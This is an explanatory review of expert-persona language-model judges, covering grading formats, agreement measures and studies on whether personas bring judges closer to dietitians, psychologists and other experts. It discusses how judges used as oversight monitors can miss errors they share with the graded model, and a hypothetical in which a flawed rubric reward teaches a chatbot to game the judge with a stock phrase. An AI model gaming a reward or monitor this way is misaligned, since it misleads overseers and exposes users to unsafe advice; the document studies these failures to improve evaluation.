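# Expert-persona model judges as substitutes for domain experts in AI oversight

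## What is an expert-persona judge, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

A model judge is a language model that grades, ranks or labels another model's output. An expert-persona judge is a model judge given an expert persona, which is an instruction telling it that it is an expert. Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes who uses insulin asks a chatbot whether he could lose weight by skipping breakfast, and the chatbot supports the idea. A second model receives the question and answer, with the instruction "you are a registered dietitian", and gives the answer four out of five. A human dietitian would probably have flagged the insulin, since missing a meal can push the blood sugar of someone who takes it dangerously low. Researchers can test whether the judge also flags this risk and whether the persona makes it more likely to do so, and they have run such tests in dietetics and other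 fields.

The wider technique is called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of it. The study found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Its questions were general, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Giving the judge an expert persona is a simple way to try to extend the method to specialist work, such as a dietitian's or a lawyer's.

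### How a judge grades, and where the persona goes

In pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the breakfast question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs for every question and twenty make 190. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They addressed this by asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer won both times.

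In rubric scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time against a written list of criteria, often with points. An answer might earn five points for warning about low blood sugar, two for telling the patient to consult his diabetes team before changing his meals, and one for plain language. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that judges scored single outputs in 42 of the 49 studies it reviewed.

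A judge can also grade against a reference answer, usually one that an expert wrote or approved. This puts the expert's knowledge into the prompt, whereas a persona only names the kind of person who would have it. On a small set of maths problems, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

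Whether graders use a rubric or choose between pairs can change the result considerably, even when the graders are human. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal work at three levels of quality for 30 tasks, then asked practising attorneys to grade it both ways. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the intended quality order and 0 means no relation to it, the pairwise choices averaged 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. The pairwise choices also took less than half the time. Model judges showed the same pattern. The result depends on how the researchers created the quality levels and on the rubrics used, so it does not settle which format is better. But it does mean that a claim that a judge "agrees with lawyers" is incomplete unless it specifies how the lawyers graded.

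The persona normally goes in the system message, a standing instruction that most chat models accept before any particular task. The grading prompt follows, with the question, the answer, the rubric or reference, and the format for the verdict. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, part of the company's guide for Chrome developers, includes a worked example with this layout. The application being tested invents mottos and colour palettes for companies. The system message tells the judge that it is "a senior brand strategist, brand identity specialist, and expert color psychologist" and asks it to be rigorous. The separate grading prompt defines a good motto and gives examples.

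Giving a model judge an expert persona is standard advice. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a later part of the same course, tells developers to set the system instructions to "a strict expert persona". Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* lists a persona as a component of the judge's instruction, with the default wording "You are an expert evaluator", and a sample in NVIDIA's *llm as a judge* documentation opens with "You are an expert judge". These last two are only minimal personas because they name no field. The Chrome guide includes a test of the finished judge against labels from human experts, which is good practice, but it doesn't include the same test without the persona.

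Personas also tend to combine a profession with directions on how strictly to grade. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tested each judge under six personas and with no system message. The strict persona is a "highly critical academic reviewer" told to lower the score when uncertain. The lenient one is a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit and forgives small factual errors. If the strict reviewer turned out to match real experts better, the cause could be the job title or the instruction to mark down when in doubt, and that instruction would work just as well without the title. Google's "strict expert" also combines a title with a level of strictness.

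### Why anyone wants a substitute, and for what

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes physician grading as slow and expensive, partly because model outputs can be long, and notes that studies therefore rely on small panels, often from one hospital or specialty. Yang and colleagues estimated the value of the attorney time behind their 30 tasks at about $48,500, assuming $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company, though much of the work was unpaid. The graders for *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business decisions, worked more than 4,000 hours. By comparison, the model grader in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, made about 7,300 judgments an hour on a single graphics processor.

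A model judge may take over any of three jobs from the expert, and a mistake costs more in some than in others.

Judges are most often used to score benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. In the review by Li and colleagues, 37 of the 49 healthcare studies used their judge for this kind of evaluation. A bad verdict on a benchmark misinforms anyone who reads the scores, but it doesn't change the model.

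Judges also supply the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the judge's score for how well the answer meets the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on through all K criteria. With the diabetes rubric above, and scores of 1 for met and 0 for unmet, an answer that is clear and mentions the diabetes team but leaves out the warning earns 2 + 1 = 3 out of 8. If that answer also says "listen to your body" and the judge wrongly counts this as the warning, it earns 8, and training will teach the chatbot to use that phrase.

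Models also write many of the rubrics, so the expert can be absent from both writing the rubric and judging with it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in medicine and science where a model drew up 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, because rubrics written by human annotators were scarce. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of a rubric at about $29.50 if a clinician writes it and $0.02 if a model does.

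The remaining job is checking deployed systems, where the judge reads what a chatbot tells real people and flags or blocks bad answers. This is oversight in the full sense of checking an AI system's behaviour so that someone catches and corrects errors and harm. It also has the least published experience, at least in medicine, where Li and colleagues found that only one of 49 studies had reached production use. They expect demand to grow because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration now require continuing evaluation of adaptive medical AI, and no hospital can have physicians reread everything.

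### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is simple to read but can easily be misleading.

Suppose domain experts (people with professional training and experience in the field) look at 100 answers and pass 90 of them. A judge passes all 100. It agrees with the experts on the 90 good answers and disagrees on the 10 bad ones, so the agreement rate is 90%, and yet it has caught nothing. Google calls this a "lazy judge". Cohen's kappa corrects for it by asking how much of the agreement would have arisen by chance:

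kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here the experts pass 90% of answers and the judge passes 100%, so both would pass an answer 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

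Other judges could reach the same 90% on the same 100 answers while doing quite different work:

| Judge | Bad answers caught (of 10) | Good answers failed (of 90) | Agreement rate | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Fails 10 answers | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Fails 20 answers | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 |

When an error would be dangerous, the judge in the bottom row is preferable despite its false alarms. The Chrome guide therefore adds recall, the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. For toxic content, the guide recommends aiming for 100% recall and accepting lower precision.

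Agreement and kappa can diverge in practice, so reporting only one can mislead. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a judge, training its weights further on expert scores, and balanced the common and rare scores in the training examples. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than wide ones. Without the balancing, accuracy on one diagnostic task stayed about the same, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge had shifted toward the most common scores. On emergency department cases, fine-tuning raised the agreement rate while kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

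When graders give points or rankings, researchers often use correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Kendall's tau, which Arnal and colleagues use, compares how two graders order each pair of answers. Six answers form 15 pairs, so if the graders put 12 pairs in the same order and 3 in opposite orders, tau is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. All three coefficients range from −1 to 1.

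Correlation does not detect consistent leniency. If an expert gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the agreement rate is 0. That hardly matters for ranking chatbots, but if the scores decide which answers are safe to show a patient, a judge that always scores one point too high will let unsafe answers through. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that the choice of measure mostly follows the form of the verdict: kappa for categories, correlation for continuous scores and win rates for pairwise choices. This is sensible, but it makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

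These numbers mean little without knowing how well the experts agree with one another on the same items. This inter-expert agreement is the usual yardstick for a judge. On one set of cases in the study by Buckley and colleagues, the best off-the-shelf judge agreed with physicians 82% of the time, and physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On another set, the best judge reached 84%, but the physicians reached 95%. Some researchers instead compare the judge with an expert consensus, which is the average or majority verdict of a panel. The Chrome guide calls for this comparison, and for the experts to reach a kappa of at least 0.61 among themselves before anyone compares a model with them.

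### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A judge's agreement with experts doesn't by itself show that its persona helps. A model judge with the persona of a cardiologist might agree with real cardiologists on 85% of answers, as often as they agree with one another, but the same model might have scored 85% without the persona. Testing the persona's effect requires running the same judge on the same items with the same rubric, once with the persona and once without, and comparing both sets of verdicts with the experts'. *SLMJury* includes a condition without a system message to allow this sort of comparison.

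How much a persona improves a judge is a separate question from how good the judge is without it. A persona might raise agreement with experts from 55% to 62% and still leave it too low for anyone to use the judge, while an excellent judge might gain nothing from a persona. Most of the evidence from specialist fields concerns the quality of judges in general, with little on personas. In the review of 49 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues counted only six that adapted the judge to medicine in any way, and persona prompting was only one of the methods among those six.

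Even high agreement may not be enough for oversight. Li and colleagues point out that a judge and the system it grades often learned from much the same data and so have the same gaps, and that the standard agreement measures cannot distinguish an accurate verdict from shared ignorance. If neither the chatbot nor its judge connects insulin with a missed breakfast, the judge gives the answer four out of five. A dietitian's label on that answer would expose the mistake, but the judge is used so that the dietitian doesn't have to read most of the answers. If such cases are rare in the sample the dietitian does read, the judge can miss every one of them and still have an agreement rate above 90%.

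## Does telling a judge to act as an expert bring it closer to real experts?

Few researchers have run the same judge with and without an expert persona and compared both sets of verdicts with those of practising specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) did so in dietetics and mental health in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They used 25 questions in each field, with two answers per question. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answers in their own fields. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with an expert persona and once without.

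With the persona, GPT-4's overall agreement with the experts rose from 64% to 68% in dietetics and from 60% to 64% in mental health. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so at face value the persona closed about a third of the gap. The graders also compared the answers on five narrower aspects, and there the results went both ways:

| Agreement with experts | Dietetics, no persona | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, no persona | Mental health, expert persona |
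| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Personalization | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |

Of the ten aspect figures, four went up, three went down and three didn't change. The biggest change by far was in mental-health clarity, which fell from 70% to 40%. Someone could cite the top row as evidence that personas help or the second row as evidence that they do harm, but the numbers are too small to support either claim.

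### One question in 25

Sixteen questions out of 25 is 64%, and 17 is 68%. If each question counts once, the gain is only one question in dietetics and one in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues don't explain how they combined the verdicts of ten experts, so the percentages could be based on something other than questions. But all four overall figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 questions. A larger pool of individual verdicts would produce that pattern only by coincidence.

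The aspect figures are thinner still. They fit whole counts out of nine, ten or 11, so the rise in dietetics accuracy from 56% to 67% is probably five out of nine becoming six out of nine. Almost every other change in the table is also a single comparison. (Dietetics clarity is an oddity, since 55% fits six out of 11 and 60% fits six out of ten. One verdict may have gone missing.)

On mental-health clarity, agreement with the experts fell from seven comparisons out of ten to four. If the persona had no real effect on agreement and merely flipped three verdicts at random, all three would go the same way, for or against the experts, a quarter of the time. A net change of that size would be more likely if it flipped more than three. With ten aspect figures in the table, one result like this is not surprising, and it is not enough to conclude that a psychologist persona makes a judge worse at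 recognizing clear writing.

How big would a study have to be? The useful quantity is the number of verdicts the persona changes. Where the judge picks the same answer with and without the persona, that question can't favour either version. Where it switches, it moves either onto the experts' choice or off it. Suppose the persona changes 20% of verdicts and raises agreement by 4 points. Then 12% of verdicts have moved towards the experts and 8% have moved away. The number of questions needed is approximately:

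n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.04² = 980

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Among 980 questions, the persona would change 196 verdicts, about 118 towards the experts and 78 away, a difference of roughly 39. If the changes were random, the difference would typically be about 14, the square root of 196. So 39 is about 2.8 times the typical noise, which matches the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

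In a study of 25 questions, the same persona would change about five verdicts. Even if all five moved towards the experts, random flipping would move all five in the same direction one time in 16, which is too often for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A study of this size therefore has almost no chance of detecting a 4-point gain, and it can't rule one out either. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumptions. For a 4-point gain, 490 would be enough if the persona changed only 10% of verdicts. For a 10-point gain, about 157 would be enough if it changed 20%.

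Running the judge costs little, so the researchers could run it with and without the expert instruction on all 980 test questions and pay experts to review only the 196 or so where the verdicts differ. This would measure how much the instruction changes the judge's agreement with experts, but not the level of agreement itself.

### What the experts wrote, and what the judge wrote

Szymanski and colleagues asked for an explanation with each choice, and these explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts pointed out advice that could harm someone and marked answers down for giving more detail than a patient could use. The judge mostly restated what an answer contained and treated longer answers as better.

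In the earlier example of the man who takes insulin, a dietitian would consider what might happen if he followed the advice, and might reject a long, well-organized answer because it suggests skipping breakfast. A judge that lists what each answer covers would record that this one includes meal timing, portion size and exercise, and would prefer it to a shorter answer that tells him to speak to his diabetes team first.

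A job title might not fix this. "You are a registered dietitian" may prompt the model to write in a dietitian's vocabulary, but it doesn't mention harm or tell the model to stop rewarding length. An instruction that did both might work better, with or without the title. Research on search engines makes it possible to compare the two kinds of instruction on samples large enough to measure small effects.

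### Naming the role against spelling out the criteria

To evaluate a search engine, someone has to decide whether each document it returns is relevant to the query. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running programme for testing search systems, employs trained assessors to do this. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), by a team at Microsoft Bing, compared GPT-4's relevance labels with those of TREC assessors on 3,000 query-document pairs.

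The team built its prompt from five optional parts: a role statement casting the model as a search quality rater, a description of what the searcher wanted, a longer narrative about it, an instruction to rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall label, and an instruction to simulate several judges. Switching each part on or off gave 32 prompts, so every prompt with the role statement has a counterpart that differs only in omitting it.

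The role statement lowered Cohen's kappa by 0.04 on average, which surprised the researchers. Kappa was lower with the role in 15 of the 16 matched pairs. Adding the role reduced it from 0.38 to 0.32 for the plainest prompt and from 0.64 to 0.61 for the best one. Asking for the two aspects raised kappa by an average of 0.21. The researchers suspect that this gain came more from working through the judgment in steps than from the particular aspects they chose.

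This is a fairly stringent test of a persona, because the role matched the human assessors' actual job. But search quality raters are trained to apply guidelines and have no special knowledge of medicine or law, so there was little expertise for the role to evoke.

The same study shows a problem that affects every test of this kind. The team reworded its best prompt 42 times without changing what it asked for, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Swapping one phrase for another with the same meaning can therefore matter several times more than adding or removing a role. If a researcher compares one prompt that has a persona with one that doesn't, some of the difference may come from incidental wording, and adding more questions won't remove it. The remedy is to test several wordings of each, which the 16 pairs did in effect but Szymanski and colleagues' single comparison could not.

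### Does it matter whether the expert fits the subject?

An irrelevant persona can serve as a control for an expert one, as a placebo does for a drug. If a judge improves as much when told that it is a nightclub designer as when told that it is a professor of education, the improvement didn't come from the expertise.

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, also on search relevance, in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. They added one sentence, "You are acting as" followed by a persona, to the start of a standard relevance prompt and changed nothing else. They sorted 140 queries from two TREC collections into nine domains, including health, law and business, and gave the judge a persona to match. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one expert persona was a sociology professor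 who researches the humanities in science education, and the deliberately unsuited persona was a designer of fashionable nightclub interiors. Each type of persona came in two versions, one from a collection of short character sketches and one from a collection of professional skill lists.

Across six models, two versions and two query collections, that makes 24 comparisons between a domain-expert persona and no persona. Agreement with the human labels rose in ten and fell in 14. The rises were small, at most 0.037 on a weighted kappa. The falls were sometimes large:

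- GPT-4o lost between 0.043 and 0.091 in all four of its comparisons.
- Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two smallest models, lost between 0.048 and 0.163.
- Llama-3.1-70B was the only model to gain in all four, by 0.001 to 0.037.
- GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen models moved in both directions, mostly by less than 0.02.

The largest gain in the study, 0.039, came when Qwen-2.5-72B was given an unsuited persona. With the matching expert persona, it gained only 0.010 on the same queries. This is a reason to be cautious about any single encouraging result.

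The content of the persona did have some effect on the models, though. The expert persona did better than the unsuited one in 16 of the 24 comparisons, worse in seven and the same in one. But for the most part, the expert persona was just less harmful than the unsuited one, and neither was reliably better than the plain prompt.

An important limitation of this evidence is that the human labels came from relevance assessors, not from doctors judging medical documents and lawyers judging legal ones. If doctors are stricter than ordinary assessors about what counts as a relevant medical page, a persona that made GPT-4o judge more like a doctor would lower its agreement with the assessors, and the improvement would appear in the results as a loss. Mohtadi and colleagues present personas as a way to find out how sensitive an evaluation is to the judge's point of view rather than to improve the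 labels, and their data are better suited to studying that sensitivity. The data do show that an expert persona can change a judge's verdicts without bringing them closer to the reference labels, which is a good reason to test a persona before relying on it.

### A very large test with little room for expertise

*SLMJury* tested personas on five small models, which judged whether a student model's answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged the answers under each of six personas and with no persona, first giving a one-word verdict and then with room to reason at length. The test included 64,824 judgments for each combination of judge and persona, so its standard error is only about 0.12 percentage points.

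When the strongest judges gave one-word verdicts, their accuracy barely changed with the persona. Across the six personas, it varied by 0.08 points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 points for Phi-4. The abstract describes this as the top judges resisting the personas. When Phi-4 was allowed to reason, its range widened to 1.36 points.

Weaker judges were much less stable. The lenient teacher persona cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's quick verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%. The strict reviewer persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned before giving a verdict. It seems that the lenient persona led Llama-3.1-8B to accept wrong answers, and that Phi-4-mini's reasoning under the strict persona led it to reject right ones. The instructions about how harshly to mark are enough to explain both drops.

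The personas did improve Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts, which were 87.6% accurate with no persona and between 88.4% and 89.7% accurate with one. All six personas produced a gain, and with a sample this large the gains are not noise. But the strict and lenient personas give nearly opposite instructions, and both helped, the lenient one slightly more. The gain probably came from having a system message at all, or from some feature the six messages shared, rather than from the character each described. A researcher who had tested only the "industry professional" against no persona would have found a real improvement and could easily have credited it to professional expertise.

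These results reveal little about whether a cardiologist persona would help a judge grade cardiology. The six personas are general types, such as a logic-focused evaluator and a safety auditor, and none is a specialist. More importantly, the judge's prompt included the correct answer and told it to check whether the student's final answer matched, ignoring the reasoning. Matching two answers takes no expertise, so the test could not show whether a persona added any. The judge's accuracy was also measured against a program that checked the answers, not against human experts. *SLMJury* warns that its findings may not extend to medical or legal reasoning.

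The test establishes more narrowly that a persona is unlikely to do much good or harm when a strong judge has a reliable reference answer and a clear yes-or-no task. It also shows that telling a weak judge how strictly to mark through a persona can do considerable harm.

### A persona that helped

*InCA* (2023), a study of conversational assistants in cars, used three language models to detect harmful content in what an assistant said to a driver. Telling the models to act as an ambassador for the car brand brought their verdicts closer to those of the study's expert judge.

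The prompt's instruction to be "highly critical of anything that may negatively impact" the brand explains much of the gain. It gave the models a criterion as well as a role, and that criterion is part of what someone checking a car maker's assistant would look for. *InCA* also treats the gain as secondary, since its main reason for using personas was to get different views of the same dialogue.

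This fits the pattern from Bing, where specifying what to assess improved agreement far more than naming an assessor. A developer who finds that "a strict clinical pharmacist who checks every dose" outperforms a plain prompt should test "check every dose" alone before concluding that the persona helped.

### Personas drawn from particular experts

A one-line job title may give a model too little information to represent an expert, and a detailed description may work better. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a study of how to label the teaching moves in tutoring sessions, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort. Two education experts had independently labelled 825 of the tutors' messages, then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. The researchers extracted a persona for each expert from that expert's doctoral thesis.

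Two copies of GPT-4o debated each of the 336 messages on which the two experts had at first disagreed. Each copy started with one expert's label, and they argued for up to ten rounds. The debates reached the experts' eventual consensus 47.6% of the time with the thesis personas and 52.1% of the time without them.

That is 160 messages against 175, a difference that may well be chance. By the reasoning used above for Szymanski and colleagues' study, it would not be significant at the 5% level if the personas changed whether the debate got the right answer on 59 or more of the 336 messages, which is quite plausible given how variable a ten-round argument is. So the result doesn't show that the personas did harm. But these personas were far more detailed than "you are an expert in education", and they described the very people whose judgment the model was meant to reproduce. If simpler personas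 fail only because they lack detail, these should have helped.

GPT-4o also labelled all 825 messages under each persona without seeing the experts' labels. It matched the consensus 40.2% of the time as one expert and 41.3% as the other. The list of possible labels was long, so both figures are well above chance, but GPT-4o was still far from reproducing either expert's decisions.

He and colleagues then gave the same task to GPT-4o and three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each persona and with none. When one model labelled the messages under different persona conditions, its labels agreed at a kappa of roughly 0.68 to 0.90, whereas different models using the same persona agreed at only 0.48 to 0.64. The choice of model is therefore likely to affect a judge's labels more than the choice of persona.

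Even with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90, a persona could still change a fair number of labels. He and colleagues don't report whether those changes brought the three newer models closer to the experts, and the other tests described here all used models from 2025 or earlier. The models developers now use as judges may respond to a persona differently, or may already apply the relevant knowledge without one. He and colleagues already have most of what a better test would need: labels from recent models with and without personas, and an expert consensus for all 825 messages. That sample is not far short of the 980 items needed to detect a 4-point gain.

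## What does an expert persona change in a model?

An expert persona doesn't change the model's weights, which store what the model learned in training. If a model never learned that a missed meal is risky for someone on insulin, the words "you are a registered dietitian" won't supply that fact. They can only make some outputs more likely than others. This can still change the tone and layout of a response, how heavily the model weighs safety or completeness, and how readily it refuses a request.

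The argument for personas is that models often don't use all the relevant information from their training. Training text includes clinical guidelines as well as magazine articles about skipping breakfast, and the answer to a plain question may draw on the magazines. Naming a profession could steer the model towards that profession's standards. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example. A user wanted code for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain prompt produced a generic prediction method. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, the answer included a warning that the aggressive fluid treatment usual in sepsis can cause dangerous brain swelling in some of these patients. That fact wasn't in the prompt, but it belongs to a clinician's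 expertise rather than a data scientist's, so the persona may simply have produced a more elaborate answer.

However, a model may learn how experts sound, or how the public imagines them, better than how they decide. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) illustrates this with courtroom judges. In an earlier experiment, its authors prompted GPT to decide as professional judges do, and it failed to mimic them. They suspected that the cause was either built-in guardrails or a naive belief in the "official story" that judges follow the law. In the newer experiment, GPT reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, while real judges did so in 52%. Many people would prefer GPT's record, but it poorly reflects how judges decide.

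### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Tests with an answer key can separate knowledge from style, because a confident tone doesn't raise the score. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tried to explain why earlier tests had conflicted. In 2023, ExpertPrompting, in which a model writes a description of the ideal expert for each question, showed gains, but a 2024 study of 162 roles found no reliable benefit.

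Hu and colleagues tested 12 personas on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Eight personas were experts in fields such as maths and writing. The other four, such as a safety monitor, described a way of behaving. Each persona came in three lengths, from a bare label ("You are a mathematician") to a paragraph.

The knowledge test was MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Even the smaller drop is about 500 questions, far too many to be noise. These figures seem to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, since the other models in the main comparison scored between 52.6% and 68.4% with no persona. The drop varied widely between models. With personas matched to the subject, Mistral-7B lost 1.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost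 22.1.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode that weakens its recall of facts. They didn't test this directly, but two of their results fit the idea. Longer personas reduced accuracy more, and the models most heavily trained to obey system messages lost the most accuracy.

Some of their numbers suggest a different cause. With a "helpful assistant" persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That persona can hardly have erased the model's knowledge of social science. The scoring method may be part of the problem. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D straight after the question, without letting it write anything, so if a prompt disrupts the choice of letter, the result looks like a loss of knowledge. Emptying Llama's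 default system message alone lowered its score by 4.4 points.

The same personas did raise scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of general questions that Zheng and colleagues used to study model judges. The largest gain was 0.65 points out of ten, and coding scores fell by the same amount. Most of these changes are uncertain because each category has only ten questions, but Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better format, tone and attention to what the user wanted.

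Refusals rose more clearly. JailbreakBench prompts are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and the longest safety monitor persona raised the share that the model refused from 53.2% (42 of 79) to 70.9% (56 of 79). Two other models, whose further training on reasoning had removed their safety training, still refused almost nothing, whichever persona they received. This is good evidence that a persona can strengthen a behavior the model already has but can't add one it lacks.

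Since the effects depended on the task, Hu and colleagues built an add-on called PRISM that turns on persona-like behaviour only for some questions. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7% and its overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5. A judge that worked this way would use a persona for some criteria and not for others.

### Names, colours and degrees

What should a useful persona do? Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, set out three requirements:

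- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
- Irrelevant details, such as a name, should make no difference.
- Relevant details should have the expected effect, so that a specialist outperforms a generalist and a graduate outperforms someone with no schooling.

They measured the first as a difference in accuracy, and the second as the worst such difference across irrelevant personas. For the third, they used Kendall's tau to compare the expected order of the personas with the order of their scores. They tested nine open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks with known answers.

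Expert personas mostly met the first requirement. Accuracy held steady or improved on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. With a specialist persona chosen for each question, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given even narrower specialists, got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

This result is more favorable to personas than the one from Hu and colleagues, and the method may explain some of the difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-sentence personas and let the models write an answer before extracting the final choice. Both decisions make a persona less likely to interfere with which letter the model selects.

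Models often failed the second requirement. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure overstates the typical effect, because the worst result among 12 names or six colours partly reflects chance. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more resistant. Instructing models to ignore irrelevant details helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters. Giving a judge a detailed backstory, such as "Dr Larissa Moreno, who loves hiking", therefore risks lowering its accuracy for no obvious benefit.

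On the third requirement, the effects usually went in the right direction but were tiny. Moving the persona one step closer to the subject, from an unrelated field to a neighbouring one or from a neighbouring field to the subject's own, added 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Replacing a historian persona with a mathematician would therefore add about four correct answers on 1,000 maths questions. One more step of specialization added 0.8 points, and one more step of education added 0.7. If the persona gave the model access to professional knowledge it didn't otherwise use, the choice of profession should matter much more.

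### Deeper, less clear and less obedient

Most expert judging concerns open-ended answers, where quality has several parts. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from one to five, with no information about which prompt had produced each one.

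The simplest persona, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", raised the score for expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. A more elaborate system, which searched a library of role descriptions and had a model pick the best match, raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to 4.01. The overall averages hardly changed because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancelled out.

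The net effect depended on the type of question. The elaborate system raised the average from 4.38 to 4.40 on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Caution and caveats are more suitable in advice than in explanations.

Ji and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though their makers have since released stronger ones. They took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, then made a matching version of each request without the role. Both versions included the same instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. The conversations ran for up to five turns, with another model playing the user.

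| Model | Expert depth (1–5), no persona | Expert depth, persona | Followed every instruction, no persona | Followed every instruction, persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89% | 60% |

The four Qwen models in the study gained even more depth, almost a full point each. But all eight models became worse at following instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily contradict the better formatting that Hu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model judge can reward an email for having a subject line and numbered points, even if the user asked for neither. In Ji and colleagues' study, models with a persona still followed instructions about titles and section labels fairly well, but declined most on word limits, required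 keywords and forbidden words. The personas seem to have made the models write more like professionals and follow the user's specifications less.

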